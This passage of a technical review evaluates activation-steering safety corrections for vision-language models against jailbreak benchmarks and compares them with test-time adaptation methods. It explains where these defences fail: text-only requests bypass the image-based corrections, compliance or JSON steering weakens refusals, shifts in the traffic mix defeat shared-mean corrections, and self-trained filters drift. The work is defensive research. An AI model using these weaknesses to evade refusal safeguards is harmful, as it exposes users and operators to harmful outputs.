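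The pictures also differ, since VLSafe uses harmless photographs and HADES uses pictures related to the harmful request. CMRM does not correct the extra shift that related pictures cause. This could explain why it did little on HADES, but not why it damaged the model's answers to harmless questions. The choice between CMRM's two versions is a less likely explanation, because Wei and colleagues used the sample-level version, which did better in the original paper.

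Wei and colleagues also tested ShiftDC on the implicitly harmful version of MM-SafetyBench, which contains the kind of request used in the original experiment. The ASR fell from 67.2% to 38.3%, close to the original drop from 70.5% to 43.6%. The poor result on HADES is therefore more likely to reflect a real limit of ShiftDC than a faulty implementation.

The captions do not seem to be ShiftDC's main problem on HADES. ECSO used captions from the same model and reduced the ASR to 30.0%, so the model refused most requests when it saw a caption instead of the picture. ShiftDC moves the activation to the captioned request's value along the safety direction, but this was apparently not enough, since the ASR remained at 67.2%. The direction came from MM-SafetyBench and may fit HADES poorly, or these refusals may also depend on other directions.

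All of these figures depend on how each study judges replies. A list of refusal phrases counts nonsense as a successful attack, because nonsense contains no refusal. Wei and colleagues combined such a list with two safety models, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4, and counted an attack as successful if at least two of the three judged the reply harmful. This corrects some of the list's errors, but it can make a broken model look safe, since both safety models would probably call nonsense harmless. For example, CMRM reduced ShareGPT4V-7B's ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 73.1% to 12.3% when the images included harmful keywords. But the model's MME score with CMRM was 701.5, so some of the apparently safe replies may have been useless.

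Even the figures for uncorrected models vary widely between papers. Wei and colleagues report an ASR of 17.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MM-SafetyBench, while Fu and colleagues, who used a language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful replies, report 36.29%. Fu and colleagues' correction reduced this to 8.72% but lowered the model's MM-Vet score by about 6%. Comparing rates before and after correction within one paper is therefore more informative than comparing final rates across papers.

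The developers of a competing method also have less reason to tune CMRM or ShiftDC carefully. Wei and colleagues tried several thresholds for JRS-Rem on their test datasets, but describe no similar search for the other two. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026), which introduces another defence, found that ShiftDC reduced the ASR of Qwen2-VL-7B from 49.38% to 14.82% across six categories of MM-SafetyBench, while the new defence reduced it to 4.71%. ShiftDC worked in both sets of tests, but the developers' own method did better each time. A retest by researchers with no method of their own would be more convincing.

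### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold makes JRS-Rem correct more of the harmful requests but also change more of the harmless ones. The table shows this trade-off for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The harmful requests here came with both a picture and keywords, so the uncorrected rates are higher than in the previous table.

| Threshold | HADES ASR | RedTeam2K ASR | MM-Vet | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
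| 1.0 (no correction) | 84.9% | 49.8% | 32.1 | 64.0% |
| 0.5 | 51.8% | 41.6% | 32.1 | 64.0% |
| 0.3 | 16.4% | 29.8% | 31.9 | 64.0% |
| 0.2 | 12.4% | 21.9% | 31.6 | 64.0% |
| 0.1 | 11.8% | 21.3% | 31.2 | 61.1% |
| 0 | 11.4% | 20.9% | 31.1 | 59.3% |

Most of the benefit on HADES comes from lowering the threshold to 0.3. Lowering it further to 0.2 reduces the ASR on RedTeam2K by another 7.9 percentage points. Below 0.2, the ASR falls by at most one more point on either dataset, while accuracy on ScienceQA drops by 4.7 points.

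That drop rises to almost 10 percentage points when only questions with images are counted. Just over half of the 4,241 ScienceQA questions have no image, so JRS-Rem leaves them unchanged, and the whole loss must fall on the other 2,017.

A threshold of 0.2 also worked well for the other two models in this test, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B. But the researchers compared thresholds on the same datasets they used for their main results. An operator with different users would need to repeat the comparison on requests like the ones those users send, including harmless ones that look risky.

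### Refusing harmless requests

ScienceQA and MME contain few questions that a cautious model would refuse. A correction could therefore leave both scores unchanged and still make the model refuse harmless requests, such as explaining how to kill (stop) a Python process. Researchers call refusing harmless requests over-refusal.

Zou and colleagues checked ShiftDC for false alarms by asking each model whether harmless requests were harmful. The share it got wrong rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. But these were ordinary questions about pictures, and a model's yes-or-no judgement of a request may not match whether it refuses.

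Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VSCBench*, built a harder test from 3,600 image-question pairs. In half of them, the same question appears with two similar images, only one of which makes it unsafe. For example, "How to extract active ingredients from this?" comes with a picture of either roses or poppies. The other half use questions whose wording either is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. GPT-4o judged the replies, counting a refusal or a warning as correct for an unsafe question and as an error for a safe one.

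They tested Internal Activation Revision, which adds a fixed vector to push activations towards safer replies, but not CMRM, ShiftDC or JRS-Rem. On questions about discrimination, Internal Activation Revision raised LLaVA-7B's accuracy from 24.3% to 74.1% on unsafe questions but lowered it from 100.0% to 86.8% on safe ones. The paper's main results table gives slightly different starting values, 30.7% and 98.1%, so the exact changes are uncertain.

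Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what share of requests are harmful. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests like those in the discrimination test, 100 of them harmful. If the first set of figures holds, the correction would make the model refuse or flag about 50 more harmful requests, but also refuse or add a warning to about 119 harmless ones.

The correction reduced over-refusal on safe discrimination questions in VLGuard-7B, a version of LLaVA retrained for safety. The model had answered only 24.4% of these questions without a refusal or warning, and the correction raised this to 55.4%. Accuracy on unsafe questions rose slightly, from 80.2% to 81.7%. The side effects evidently depend on the model, so a test on LLaVA can't show how a correction will affect a more cautious model.

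### Newer models and text-only requests

Newer models often have much less lost safety to restore. Wei and colleagues tested JRS-Rem on three generations of Qwen models, again using images with keywords. On HADES, it reduced the ASR from 14.9% to 2.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B, from 11.1% to 2.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 2.4% to 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The last reduction, 1.5 percentage points, corresponds to roughly ten requests. JRS-Rem also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on ScienceQA's harmless science questions by 1.5 points, from 86.8% to 85.3%.

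A model with a low ASR on HADES may still be vulnerable to other attacks, and a correction might help with those. All of these experiments used fairly small open models. The largest had 19 billion parameters for CMRM and JRS-Rem, and 34 billion for ShiftDC. On the latter, LLaVA-1.6-34B, ShiftDC reduced the ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 58.4% to 34.6%, again with keywords in the images.

JRS-Rem also does nothing against text-only attacks. It measures the difference between a request with and without its image, which is zero when there is no image. CMRM and ShiftDC are likewise designed to undo the effect of an image, so an attacker may do better by leaving the image out. In Zou and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 59.6% of malware requests sent as plain text, compared with 10.2% when the requests came with images and ShiftDC was applied.

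### Steering that weakens refusals

Operators also change activations for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making a model more helpful or controlling the format of its replies. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects refusals in three text-only chat models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. The study used two kinds of steering vector, both computed from harmless data.

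The first vector was the direction that separated the beginnings of refusals from the beginnings of helpful replies, when both were paired with 100 harmless instructions. Steering away from refusal was meant to stop the models rejecting harmless requests. The second vector was the average difference between requests with and without an instruction to reply in JSON, a format that software can read easily.

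Both vectors worked as intended. Steering for compliance reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% for Gemma-7B and from 2% to 0% for Llama-3-8B. Steering for JSON raised the share of replies that were valid JSON from 61% to 74% for Llama-2-7B.

The researchers then sent the steered models 400 undisguised harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. Compliance steering raised Llama-3-8B's ASR from 2% to 38.5%, a large loss of safety for a model that had refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering. JSON steering raised Llama-2-7B's ASR from 0% to 11.5%, even though its vector came from formatting instructions. Steering also made existing attacks more effective. One automated attack succeeded on 77% of requests against the unsteered Llama-2-7B, 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering.

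The steering changed the models' predictions most in the first few words of a reply. This may explain the JSON result, since a reply that has to start in a fixed format is less likely to start with a refusal. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, steering also moved about 60% of harmful requests to the harmless side of a boundary. This is weaker evidence, because such a plot can distort distances between activations. In a preliminary test, adding harmful prompts to the data used to compute the compliance vector reduced the damage.

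Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the steering vector, its strength or the layers it modifies change. Operators should also repeat the tests when they combine such steering with a safety correction for images. ShiftDC, for example, uses the model's response to a captioned version of the request as its reference. If JSON steering has already made the model answer the captioned version, returning the activation to that reference would not restore the refusal.

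## How does test-time adaptation recentre activations, and which safety corrections do the same?

CMRM, ShiftDC and JRS-Rem measure how far an image shifts a request's activations by running the request again without the image. Test-time adaptation can't do this for an image classifier, because the image is the only input. It instead compares averages, usually the mean activation over recent images and a mean from familiar conditions. The subtraction that follows is nearly the same as in a safety correction. But a mean depends on which inputs it includes, so a mean over many users' requests can change for reasons unrelated to images.

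Three TTA schemes show how this works. None of them needs gradients, the quantities that training uses to update a model's weights.

### Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics

The simplest scheme replaces the stored mean and variance in an image classifier's batch-normalisation layers with those of the current batch of test pictures. Such a layer handles each channel separately. A channel is one feature that the network computes across the picture, such as the strength of horizontal edges. For each channel, the layer computes

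normalised activation = (activation − mean) / √(variance + a tiny constant)

and then applies a scale and an offset learned in training.

Suppose a channel had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and fog lowers these to 2 and 1. An activation of 3 is then above average for a foggy picture. Normalizing it with the stored training values gives (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so later layers receive a below-average signal. Using the re-estimated values instead gives (3 − 2)/1 = 1, which is correctly above average.

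Two papers established the method as a standard baseline. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposed it for services that receive many inputs at once and can process them as a batch. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) added a safeguard for small batches, which is to mix the new values with the stored ones:

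mean used = (N × training mean + n × batch mean) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of pictures in the batch, and N is the number of pictures the training mean counts as. If N is 16, a batch of 16 pictures supplies half of the combined mean, while a single picture supplies about 6%.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested the basic method on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths to 10,000 small photographs. Re-estimating the statistics from batches of 200 photographs raised accuracy by an average of 12.17 percentage points across the 75 conditions. The gain was 3.5 points at the mildest strength and 23.1 at the strongest. Under the heaviest impulse noise, which corrupts random pixels, accuracy rose from 27.08% to 63.73%.

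Accuracy fell in seven of the 75 conditions. These were mild changes, such as slight brightening or thin fog, on which the unadapted model was already right at least 90% of the time. The losses were small (0.79 points for the slightest brightening) and occurred because the method replaced a good stored mean with a noisier one from a few hundred pictures when there was almost no shift to correct. Larger batches reduce that noise, and on six of the corruptions accuracy rose from 82.27% with batches of 32 to 83.62% with batches of 512. Similarly, JRS-Rem slightly lowered the science score of Qwen3-VL-8B, which had little lost safety to restore.

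This method keeps nothing from one batch to the next. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran it on a stream of 256 batches in which the type of corruption kept changing. Its accuracy on noisy pictures was 72.46% both when they first appeared and after 160 batches of other corruptions.

Language models cannot use the method directly because they have no stored batch mean to replace. They normalise each token's activation using only the numbers in that activation, so recentring has to be added as a separate step. FOA and NEO add such a step to Vision Transformers (ViTs), image classifiers with an architecture much like a language model's.

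### FOA: shifting towards a stored mean

Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, designed Forward-Optimization Adaptation (FOA) for phones and specialised chips that can run a model but cannot train it. One part of FOA recentres the last activation before the classifier's final layer. Before deployment, the operator runs a small set of pictures from familiar conditions through the model and stores their mean activation, the source mean. The pictures need no labels, and 32 of them are enough for ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. During use, FOA tracks a second mean and moves each activation by the difference:

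running mean = 0.1 × mean of the current batch + 0.9 × previous running mean

corrected activation = activation + γ × (source mean − running mean)

The number γ sets the size of the step. At γ = 1 this is full recentering.

The weight of 0.1 makes the running mean steady but slow to adapt. If the weather suddenly changes from snow to fog, the running mean covers about 65% of the distance to its new value in ten batches and 88% in twenty. Until it catches up, FOA removes a mixture of the old shift and the new one.

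FOA also places a few extra vectors, called a prompt, in front of the vectors that represent the picture. For each batch, it tries several candidate prompts and keeps the predictions from the one that scores best. The score depends on how confident the predictions are and how closely the means and spreads of the activations match the stored ones at every layer.

With both recentering and the prompt, FOA's ViT reached 66.3% accuracy on ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet. Tent, which updates some of the model's weights during use, reached 59.6% and needed about six times as much memory. These figures do not show how much of FOA's gain comes from each part.

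### NEO: subtracting the mean of everything seen so far

NEO, the method that Murphy and colleagues developed, drops both the prompt search and the source mean, which leaves only the running mean:

corrected activation = activation − running mean

To justify this, the researchers split the effect of a corruption into three parts:

corrupted activation = clean activation + global shift + class shift + individual remainder

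The global shift is the mean of all corrupted pictures minus the mean of all clean ones. The class shift is the extra movement that pictures of one class share. Suppose noise moves the average picture by (3, 1) and the average dog picture by (4, 1). The class shift for dogs is then (1, 0). If one dog picture moves by (4, 3), subtracting both shifts leaves an individual remainder of (0, 2).

Removing the class shift as well as the global one brought the activations only slightly closer in direction to the clean ones, and it moved their lengths further away. The average difference in length between a clean activation and its corrupted version was 4.33 before any correction, 3.65 after removing the global shift, and 5.47 after removing both. In the theory behind NEO, direction determines which class the model predicts, while length affects only its confidence. So a method given each picture's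 class would gain little over one given only the global shift.

NEO's assumption that the clean mean is zero worked well for the ViT in this experiment. Subtracting the corrupted mean gave an average cosine similarity of 0.49 with the clean activations, compared with 0.51 for the true global shift, and the difference in length was almost the same for both.

The theoretical reason for the assumption is neural collapse. When a classifier trains for long enough on equal numbers of pictures from each class, the class means tend to settle at equal distances around zero, like the corners of a triangle around its centre, so they average to zero. This argument covers only the layer just before the final one, and it requires balanced classes. There is no similar reason to expect a VLM's mean activation to be zero in the middle layers, where many safety corrections work, so a safety version of NEO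 would need a measured reference mean, as FOA does.

NEO raised the average accuracy of ViT-Base, a model with 86 million parameters, from 55.6% to 59.2% on ImageNet-C. The paper's abstract reports this result for a single batch of 64 images, and its main results table reports the same figure for 512. These are compatible because Murphy and colleagues found that images after the first 64 added very little. Accuracy rose for all 15 types of corruption, most for reduced contrast (from 32.6% to 58.2%) and least for increased brightness (from 77.9% to 78.3%).

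In the same test, FOA reached 58.4%, well below the figure its developers report, perhaps because the prompt search has little time to improve over 512 images.

A mean computed on one type of noise or blur also worked well on similar types. An operator could therefore sometimes compute the mean once and store it, which would turn NEO into a frozen correction.

NEO adds the current batch to the running mean before subtracting that mean from the batch's activations. If pictures arrive one at a time, the mean after the first picture is that picture's own activation, so the corrected activation is exactly zero and the model has nothing to base a prediction on. The problem fades as more pictures arrive, but an input that contributes to the mean can still cancel part of its own signal.

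### Which safety corrections work this way?

The table compares the three schemes with the safety corrections for VLMs. The last column shows whose results depend on the same estimate.

| Method | What it estimates | From whose data | When | What persists | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, re-estimated | Mean and variance of each channel | The current test batch | Every batch | Nothing | Everyone in the batch |
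| FOA | A source mean and a running mean | Stored pictures; the test stream | Source mean before deployment, running mean every batch | Both means and the state of the prompt search | Everyone in the stream |
| NEO | The mean of all activations so far | The test stream | Every batch | The running mean | Everyone in the stream |
| CMRM, dataset-level | The main direction of the shift from a blank image | A calibration set, which can be the target requests | Before deployment | One vector per layer | All users |
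| CMRM, sample-level | The shift from a blank image | The current request | Every request | Nothing | Nobody |
| ShiftDC | A safety direction and the shift from caption to image | 320 calibration requests; the current request | Direction before deployment, shift every request | The direction | All users share the direction, nobody the shift |
| JRS-Rem | A jailbreak direction and the shift from text to image | 100 calibration requests; the current request | Direction before deployment, shift every request | The direction and a threshold | All users share the direction, nobody the shift |

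None of the safety corrections in the table learns from one user's request and applies the result to the next. Test-time adaptation (TTA) methods normally do carry changes over to later inputs. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao, 2026) compares 13 earlier TTA methods, and 12 of them do this.

Much of the difference comes from the second run. CMRM, ShiftDC and JRS-Rem compare two versions of the same request, so the text's contribution largely cancels. The comparison takes time. Zou and colleagues measured an increase from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds per response when they added ShiftDC to LLaVA-1.5-7B, mostly because the model has to write a caption. NEO adds almost no computation, which could make a shared running mean attractive to an operator with many users.

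Dataset-level CMRM comes closest to test-time adaptation. Liu and colleagues define its vector over the "target dataset", meaning the requests that the method will correct. An operator could compute the vector from a day's requests without labelling them as harmful or harmless. The correction would still be frozen, but it would be fitted to the operator's own users.

Liu and colleagues ran a version of this experiment, computing the vector from the whole of VLSafe, their set of malicious questions, and then testing it on VLSafe. Compared with a vector from their usual mixture of requests, this lowered the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 5.41% to 2.93% but raised that of ShareGPT4V from 1.91% to 8.90%. The usual mixture is more varied, which may have given ShareGPT4V a better estimate of the shift.

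Some recent work on image classifiers has moved closer to the design of the safety corrections. Sabour and colleagues train small add-on modules before deployment, using pairs of pictures in which one is a more corrupted copy of the other. The pairs play the same role as CMRM's runs with and without a blank image, since both pictures show the same thing. During use, the method keeps the modules fixed, adjusts only how strongly they act, and resets this strength afterwards. On CIFAR-100-C, a similar test set with 100 classes, this raised a ViT's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points to 74.9% under the strongest corruptions.

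### When the mix of inputs changes

Subtracting a shared mean works only if the content of the inputs averages out. With a balanced mix of pictures, the mean of a snowy batch differs from the clean mean mainly because of the snow. If a batch contains only dogs, its mean also reflects what dogs look like, and subtracting it removes those shared features along with the effect of the snow.

A label shift is a change in how common each class is. In a pure label shift, the pictures within each class look the same as before. Xiao and Snoek note that the large majority of TTA methods focus on covariate shift instead. For the basic version of NEO, Murphy and colleagues likewise assume that all test pictures come from one distribution.

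This weakness has been known in test-time adaptation since at least 2022, when *NOTE* considered streams in which neighbouring inputs resemble each other, as video frames do. Averaging over a batch is meant to cancel what is peculiar to each picture, but when the pictures are alike, the average retains information that the classifier needs, and normalisation removes that information. To avoid this, *NOTE* keeps the stored training statistics and adjusts them separately for each picture.

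*Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) tested existing methods on several datasets, models and realistic kinds of shift, and found that on the whole they did worse than no adaptation. Its own method, LAME, adjusts only the model's output probabilities, so that similar pictures tend to get the same label. This helps when a stream contains runs of related pictures, but not noticeably when they arrive in random order. Murphy and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet-C is consistent with this, as LAME scored 54.2% and the unadapted model 55.6%.

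*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) introduced a method called SAR and tested it on streams with imbalanced classes. Its successor, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), reports results for a network with batch normalisation on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The network's accuracy was 36.2% without adaptation and fell to 6.6% with Tent on an imbalanced stream.

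Tent both re-estimates the batch statistics and trains the model to make more confident predictions, so either step could have caused the harm. But the same training did not harm two models that normalise each picture separately, which improved from 40.8% to 41.7% and from 43.1% to 45.2%. The models differ in other ways too, but re-estimating the batch statistics seems to be the main cause.

In a 2026 study, Guha Majumdar and Saha found that accuracy stayed stable over 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C, which has equal numbers of pictures in each class. They changed the corruption and the batch size but not the class mix, so the result gives little evidence about a stream whose content changes and does not settle how serious the problem is today.

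For a safety correction, the classes that matter are harmful and harmless requests. The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a model has one activation that governs refusal. As text, harmless requests have the value 0 and harmful ones the value 4, and the model refuses anything above 2. Attaching an image lowers every value by 3, so harmful requests drop to 1 and the model answers them. The operator recentres activations with a shared mean:

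estimated shift = mean of current requests − reference mean

If the reference set contains 10% harmful requests, its mean is 0.4. When the users' requests have the same mix, their mean is −2.6, so the estimated shift is −3 and the correction is exact. The table shows what happens when the mix changes.

| Harmful share in the reference | Harmful share in the stream | Estimated shift | Harmless requests land at | Harmful requests land at | Result |
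|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −3.0 | 0 | 4 | Correct |
| 10% | 70% | −0.6 | −2.4 | 1.6 | The model answers harmful requests |
| 60% | 0% | −5.4 | 2.4 | (none) | The model refuses harmless requests |

In the second row, the many harmful requests raise the stream's mean to −0.2. This offsets most of the downward shift from the images, so the correction adds back only 0.6 instead of 3. In the third row, the reference mean is 2.4 because most of the reference requests were harmful. The correction then compensates for the absence of harmful requests as well as for the images' effect, which pushes every harmless request over the threshold.

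As long as images shift all requests equally, the result follows a simple rule:

corrected activation = text-only activation + (reference share − current share) × (harmful mean − harmless mean)

The last bracket is the difference-in-means direction that many safety methods use to control refusal. A change in the share of harmful requests therefore moves the shared mean along this direction, which the correction is supposed to protect. Leaving the direction out of the recentering would avoid the error, but it would not restore the refusal signal that the images weakened.

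In the illustration, the two shares have to differ by more than 50 percentage points before the model makes mistakes. Real requests vary, so the model would get some wrong at a much smaller difference. For example, with a reference share of 10% and a stream that is 30% harmful, a mildly worded harmful request with a value of 2.5 as text would move to 1.7, and the model would answer it.

A running mean delays the failure without preventing it. Suppose the operator gives each new batch a weight of 0.1, as FOA does, and the harmful share suddenly rises from 10% to 70%. The model would keep refusing harmful requests for 17 batches and start answering them at the 18th. Computing a fresh mean for each batch removes this delay but makes small batches risky. If a batch contains only one request, that request is its own mean, so it is always shifted to the reference mean. With the 10% reference, every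 request would be shifted to 0.4 and answered, harmful or not.

One might try to estimate the current mix and adjust for it. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) covers an image-classification method, ROID, that estimates how common each class is from the model's average predictions on a batch. It then pulls the estimate towards equal shares:

smoothed share = (average predicted share + γ) / (1 + γ × number of classes)

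Here γ sets the amount of smoothing. A safety correction could similarly estimate the share of harmful requests by counting refusals, then choose a reference mean to match. But the images have already disrupted the decisions being counted. In the stream with 70% harmful requests, no harmful request exceeds 2 before the correction, so the estimated harmful share would be 0%. The reference mean would then also be 0, and harmful requests would land at 1.2, lower than with the fixed reference.

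Smoothing would help in this case. With γ = 0.5, the estimate rises to 25% and harmful requests land at 2.2, just above the threshold. However, every stream in which the model refuses nothing would get the same 25% estimate, even one with no harmful requests, so the estimate depends more on the operator's choice of γ than on the actual mix of requests.

Per-request corrections avoid the problem because each request has its own reference. For example, if a harmful request is at 1 and its text-only version is at 4, the measured shift is −3 regardless of what other users send. The text-only version must still contain the harm for this to work.

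Dataset-level CMRM also compares each request with and without an image, so a change in the mix of harmful and harmless requests matters less than it would for NEO. The mix wouldn't matter at all if images shifted every request equally, but Wei and colleagues found that the shift along the jailbreak direction was close to zero for harmless requests and much larger for harmful ones that the model answered. Suppose images lower harmful requests by 3 and harmless ones by 1. If CMRM used the average difference, a calibration set with 10% harmful requests would give a shift of −1.2. Harmful requests would then end up at 2.2 instead of 4, which leaves little margin.

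### Why one class was enough for NEO

One of Murphy and colleagues' results seems to contradict this. They adapted NEO to 50 corrupted images from a single ImageNet class, the most imbalanced stream possible, and its accuracy on the other 999 classes rose by more than 3 percentage points. Using images from 50 classes instead made no noticeable difference.

Neural collapse may explain this, because it spreads the class means evenly around zero. With 1,000 classes, the directions of any two means are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about −0.001. Suppose NEO has processed only corrupted pictures of dogs. Its running mean then contains the global shift plus the dog direction. Subtracting this mean from the activation for a picture of a teapot removes the global shift. It also subtracts the dog direction, but this barely affects how strongly the activation points towards "teapot",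 so the classifier can still pick the right answer.

Subtracting the dog mean harms pictures of dogs, because it removes the signal that identifies them and leaves them near zero, where no class stands out. The experiment measured accuracy on the other 999 classes, so it would not have detected this. Even in a balanced test of all 1,000 classes, losing one class completely would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. FOA's source mean benefits from the same geometry, since it can be computed from only 32 pictures, which cover at most 32 of the 1,000 classes.

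A decision between refusing and answering has only two classes. If the two class means balance around zero, they must point in opposite directions, for example at −2 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones, with the boundary at 0. If every request in a stream is harmless, subtracting the stream's mean moves them all to 0, onto the boundary. A stream of only harmful requests also ends up at 0. The class that supplied the mean again loses its signal, but here that class is half of all the classes and includes every request the service is currently handling.

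Real models are more complicated than this. Refusal may depend on several directions, and the activations for harmful requests about different topics may partly cancel when averaged. But the 999-class result doesn't show that a shared mean would be safe for refusals, because most of the robustness in that result comes from having many classes.

The same effect could distort tests of a stateful safety correction. VLSafe contains only malicious questions and ScienceQA only harmless ones. In the illustration, a correction whose reference is 10% harmful would work perfectly on traffic that is also 10% harmful. On a stream like VLSafe, it would move harmful requests from 1 down to 0.4, further from refusal than with no correction. A correction with an all-harmful reference would score perfectly on VLSafe but refuse every question in ScienceQA. A proper test needs streams that mix harmful and harmless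 requests in varying proportions.

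## When do errors accumulate until a model collapses?

A running mean like NEO's only averages the activations it receives, but many test-time adaptation methods train the model on its own predictions. If a prediction is wrong, the update makes similar mistakes more likely on later inputs, and those mistakes become training targets too. This error accumulation can end in collapse, where the model gives nearly all inputs the same few answers.

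### Tent and the reward for confidence

The best-known example is Tent. To measure the confidence that it trains for, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, use the entropy of a prediction:

entropy = −(sum over all classes of p × log p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to a class. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 when each has a probability of 50%, 0.33 when one has 90%, and 0 when one has 100%. After each batch, Tent adjusts the scales and offsets in the normalisation layers, less than 1% of the model's parameters, to lower the batch's average entropy. The new values apply from the next batch on.

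This often works because confident predictions are more likely to be correct. On ImageNet-C, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating the batch statistics alone.

But the formula doesn't use the correct labels. Suppose a batch has five cats and five dogs. The entropy is 0 if the model gives the right label probability 1 for all ten, but also if it gives "cat" probability 1 for all ten. Wang and colleagues noted this problem for a single picture, where the model can simply put all the probability on the class it already rates most likely. They therefore trained on whole batches with shared parameters. One small set of scales and offsets then has to suit many different pictures, which makes the shortcut harder to reach, although giving every picture the same label with probability 1 still achieves the lowest possible entropy.

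The method also depends on the model being mostly right to begin with. A classifier trained on handwritten digits was wrong 71.3% of the time when reading house numbers from street photographs, and Tent increased its error rate to 79.8%.

A later method, SLR, adds a term that rewards spreading predictions evenly over the classes. In the example, this would rule out calling every picture a cat, but it would also penalise the right answer for a batch that contains only cats.

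### Longer streams, 2022 and 2023

CoTTA, published in 2022, was an early attempt to make adaptation last. It keeps two copies of the model, a teacher that labels each picture and a student that trains to match those labels. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. CoTTA also restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step.

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) suspected that existing tests were too short to show whether such methods stayed stable. They built streams of 7.5 million images, ten times the usual length, in which one corruption gradually fades as another grows. The table compares accuracy on the older test and on a set of long streams of about the same difficulty.

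| Method | 750,000 images | 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Re-estimated batch statistics | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA is a version of Tent that skips uncertain and repetitive predictions. It looked like one of the best methods on the shorter test but was almost useless on the longer one. EATA adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values, which kept it stable here. With a Vision Transformer, however, EATA scored 38.5% on the long streams, below the unadapted model's 42.0%.

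Tent also re-estimates the batch statistics, so the gap between 27.9% and 1.4% comes from the training it adds. Re-estimating the statistics alone did not cause collapse, and it uses only the incoming images, not the model's predictions.

Press and colleagues call a model "collapsed" if it is less accurate than it was before adaptation. This definition is looser than requiring a model to give nearly all inputs the same few answers, because it includes models that have become only somewhat worse. They also found that the size of the adapted weights kept growing during training, but the growth became dramatic only after accuracy had collapsed, so it would not have served as a warning.

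### When does drift turn into collapse?

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) analyses the process in a simpler setting, using a classifier that sorts numbers into two classes. The classifier stores a mean and a spread for each class, assigns each new number to the class that fits better, and then moves that class's mean towards the numbers just assigned to it. The classifier starts perfect, and the researchers force it to make errors by relabelling some class 1 inputs as class 0.

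These errors pull the class 0 mean towards class 1. In their analysis, it keeps moving as long as

error share > 1 − (distance from the estimated class 0 mean to the true class 1 mean) / (distance between the true means)

The error share is the fraction of inputs labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. Suppose the true means are 0 and 4 and the classes are equally common. At the start, the estimated class 0 mean is 0, so the right-hand side is 1 − 4/4 = 0, and any error moves the estimate. When the estimate reaches 1, the right-hand side is 1 − 3/4 = 25%. If the error share stays at 25%, the estimate stops drifting at 1.

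Collapse therefore requires the errors to keep growing as the estimate moves. In the example, this can continue until the error share reaches 50%, when the classifier assigns everything to class 0 and that class's mean settles at 2, the average of all the inputs. The update rate affects how fast the mean moves but does not appear in the condition, so slower updates can delay collapse but do not rule it out.

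The analysis doesn't explain where the errors come from, because the researchers added them by hand. In a real system, the drift itself has to cause new errors.

### Illustration: a filter that trusts its own verdicts

The following example uses invented numbers to show how that might happen in a safety filter. The filter scores each request and blocks any that score above a threshold. It stores two centroids, the average scores of the requests it has judged benign and harmful, and puts the threshold midway between them. After each round, it recomputes both centroids from its own verdicts.

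Each round has 100 benign requests that all score 0 and 100 harmful ones with scores spread evenly from 1 to 5. With correct labels, the centroids would be 0 and 3, so the filter's threshold starts halfway between them, at 1.5.

| Round | Threshold | Harmful requests missed | New benign centroid | New harmful centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 12.5% | 0.14 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 17.4% | 0.20 | 3.35 |
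| 3 | 1.77 | 19.3% | 0.22 | 3.39 |
| Eventually | 1.83 | 20.7% | 0.24 | 3.41 |

The filter misses the mildest harmful requests. Counting them as benign raises the benign centroid. It also raises the harmful centroid, because only the more blatant requests remain in that group. Both changes raise the threshold, so the filter misses more harmful requests in the next round.

The drift stops at about 1.83. The benign requests at 0 still largely determine the benign centroid, and the filter always blocks the most blatant harmful requests. It ends up missing about 21% of harmful requests, which is much worse than at the start but not a collapse.

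An operator might not notice the drift, because the share of all requests that the filter blocks falls only from 44% to 40%, which could equally mean that users had become slightly better behaved. Giving each new round a weight of 0.1 would slow the drift, but the threshold would still end up at 1.83. How far it drifts depends on the mix of requests. With 10 benign requests per round instead of 100, the threshold would settle at about 2.64, and the filter would miss 41% of harmful requests.

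### Resetting the model

The simplest remedy is to restore the original weights from time to time. RDumb, the last method in the table of long streams, is ETA with a full reset every 1,000 batches. It works because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. On separate test corruptions, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 batches, so it recovers quickly after a reset.

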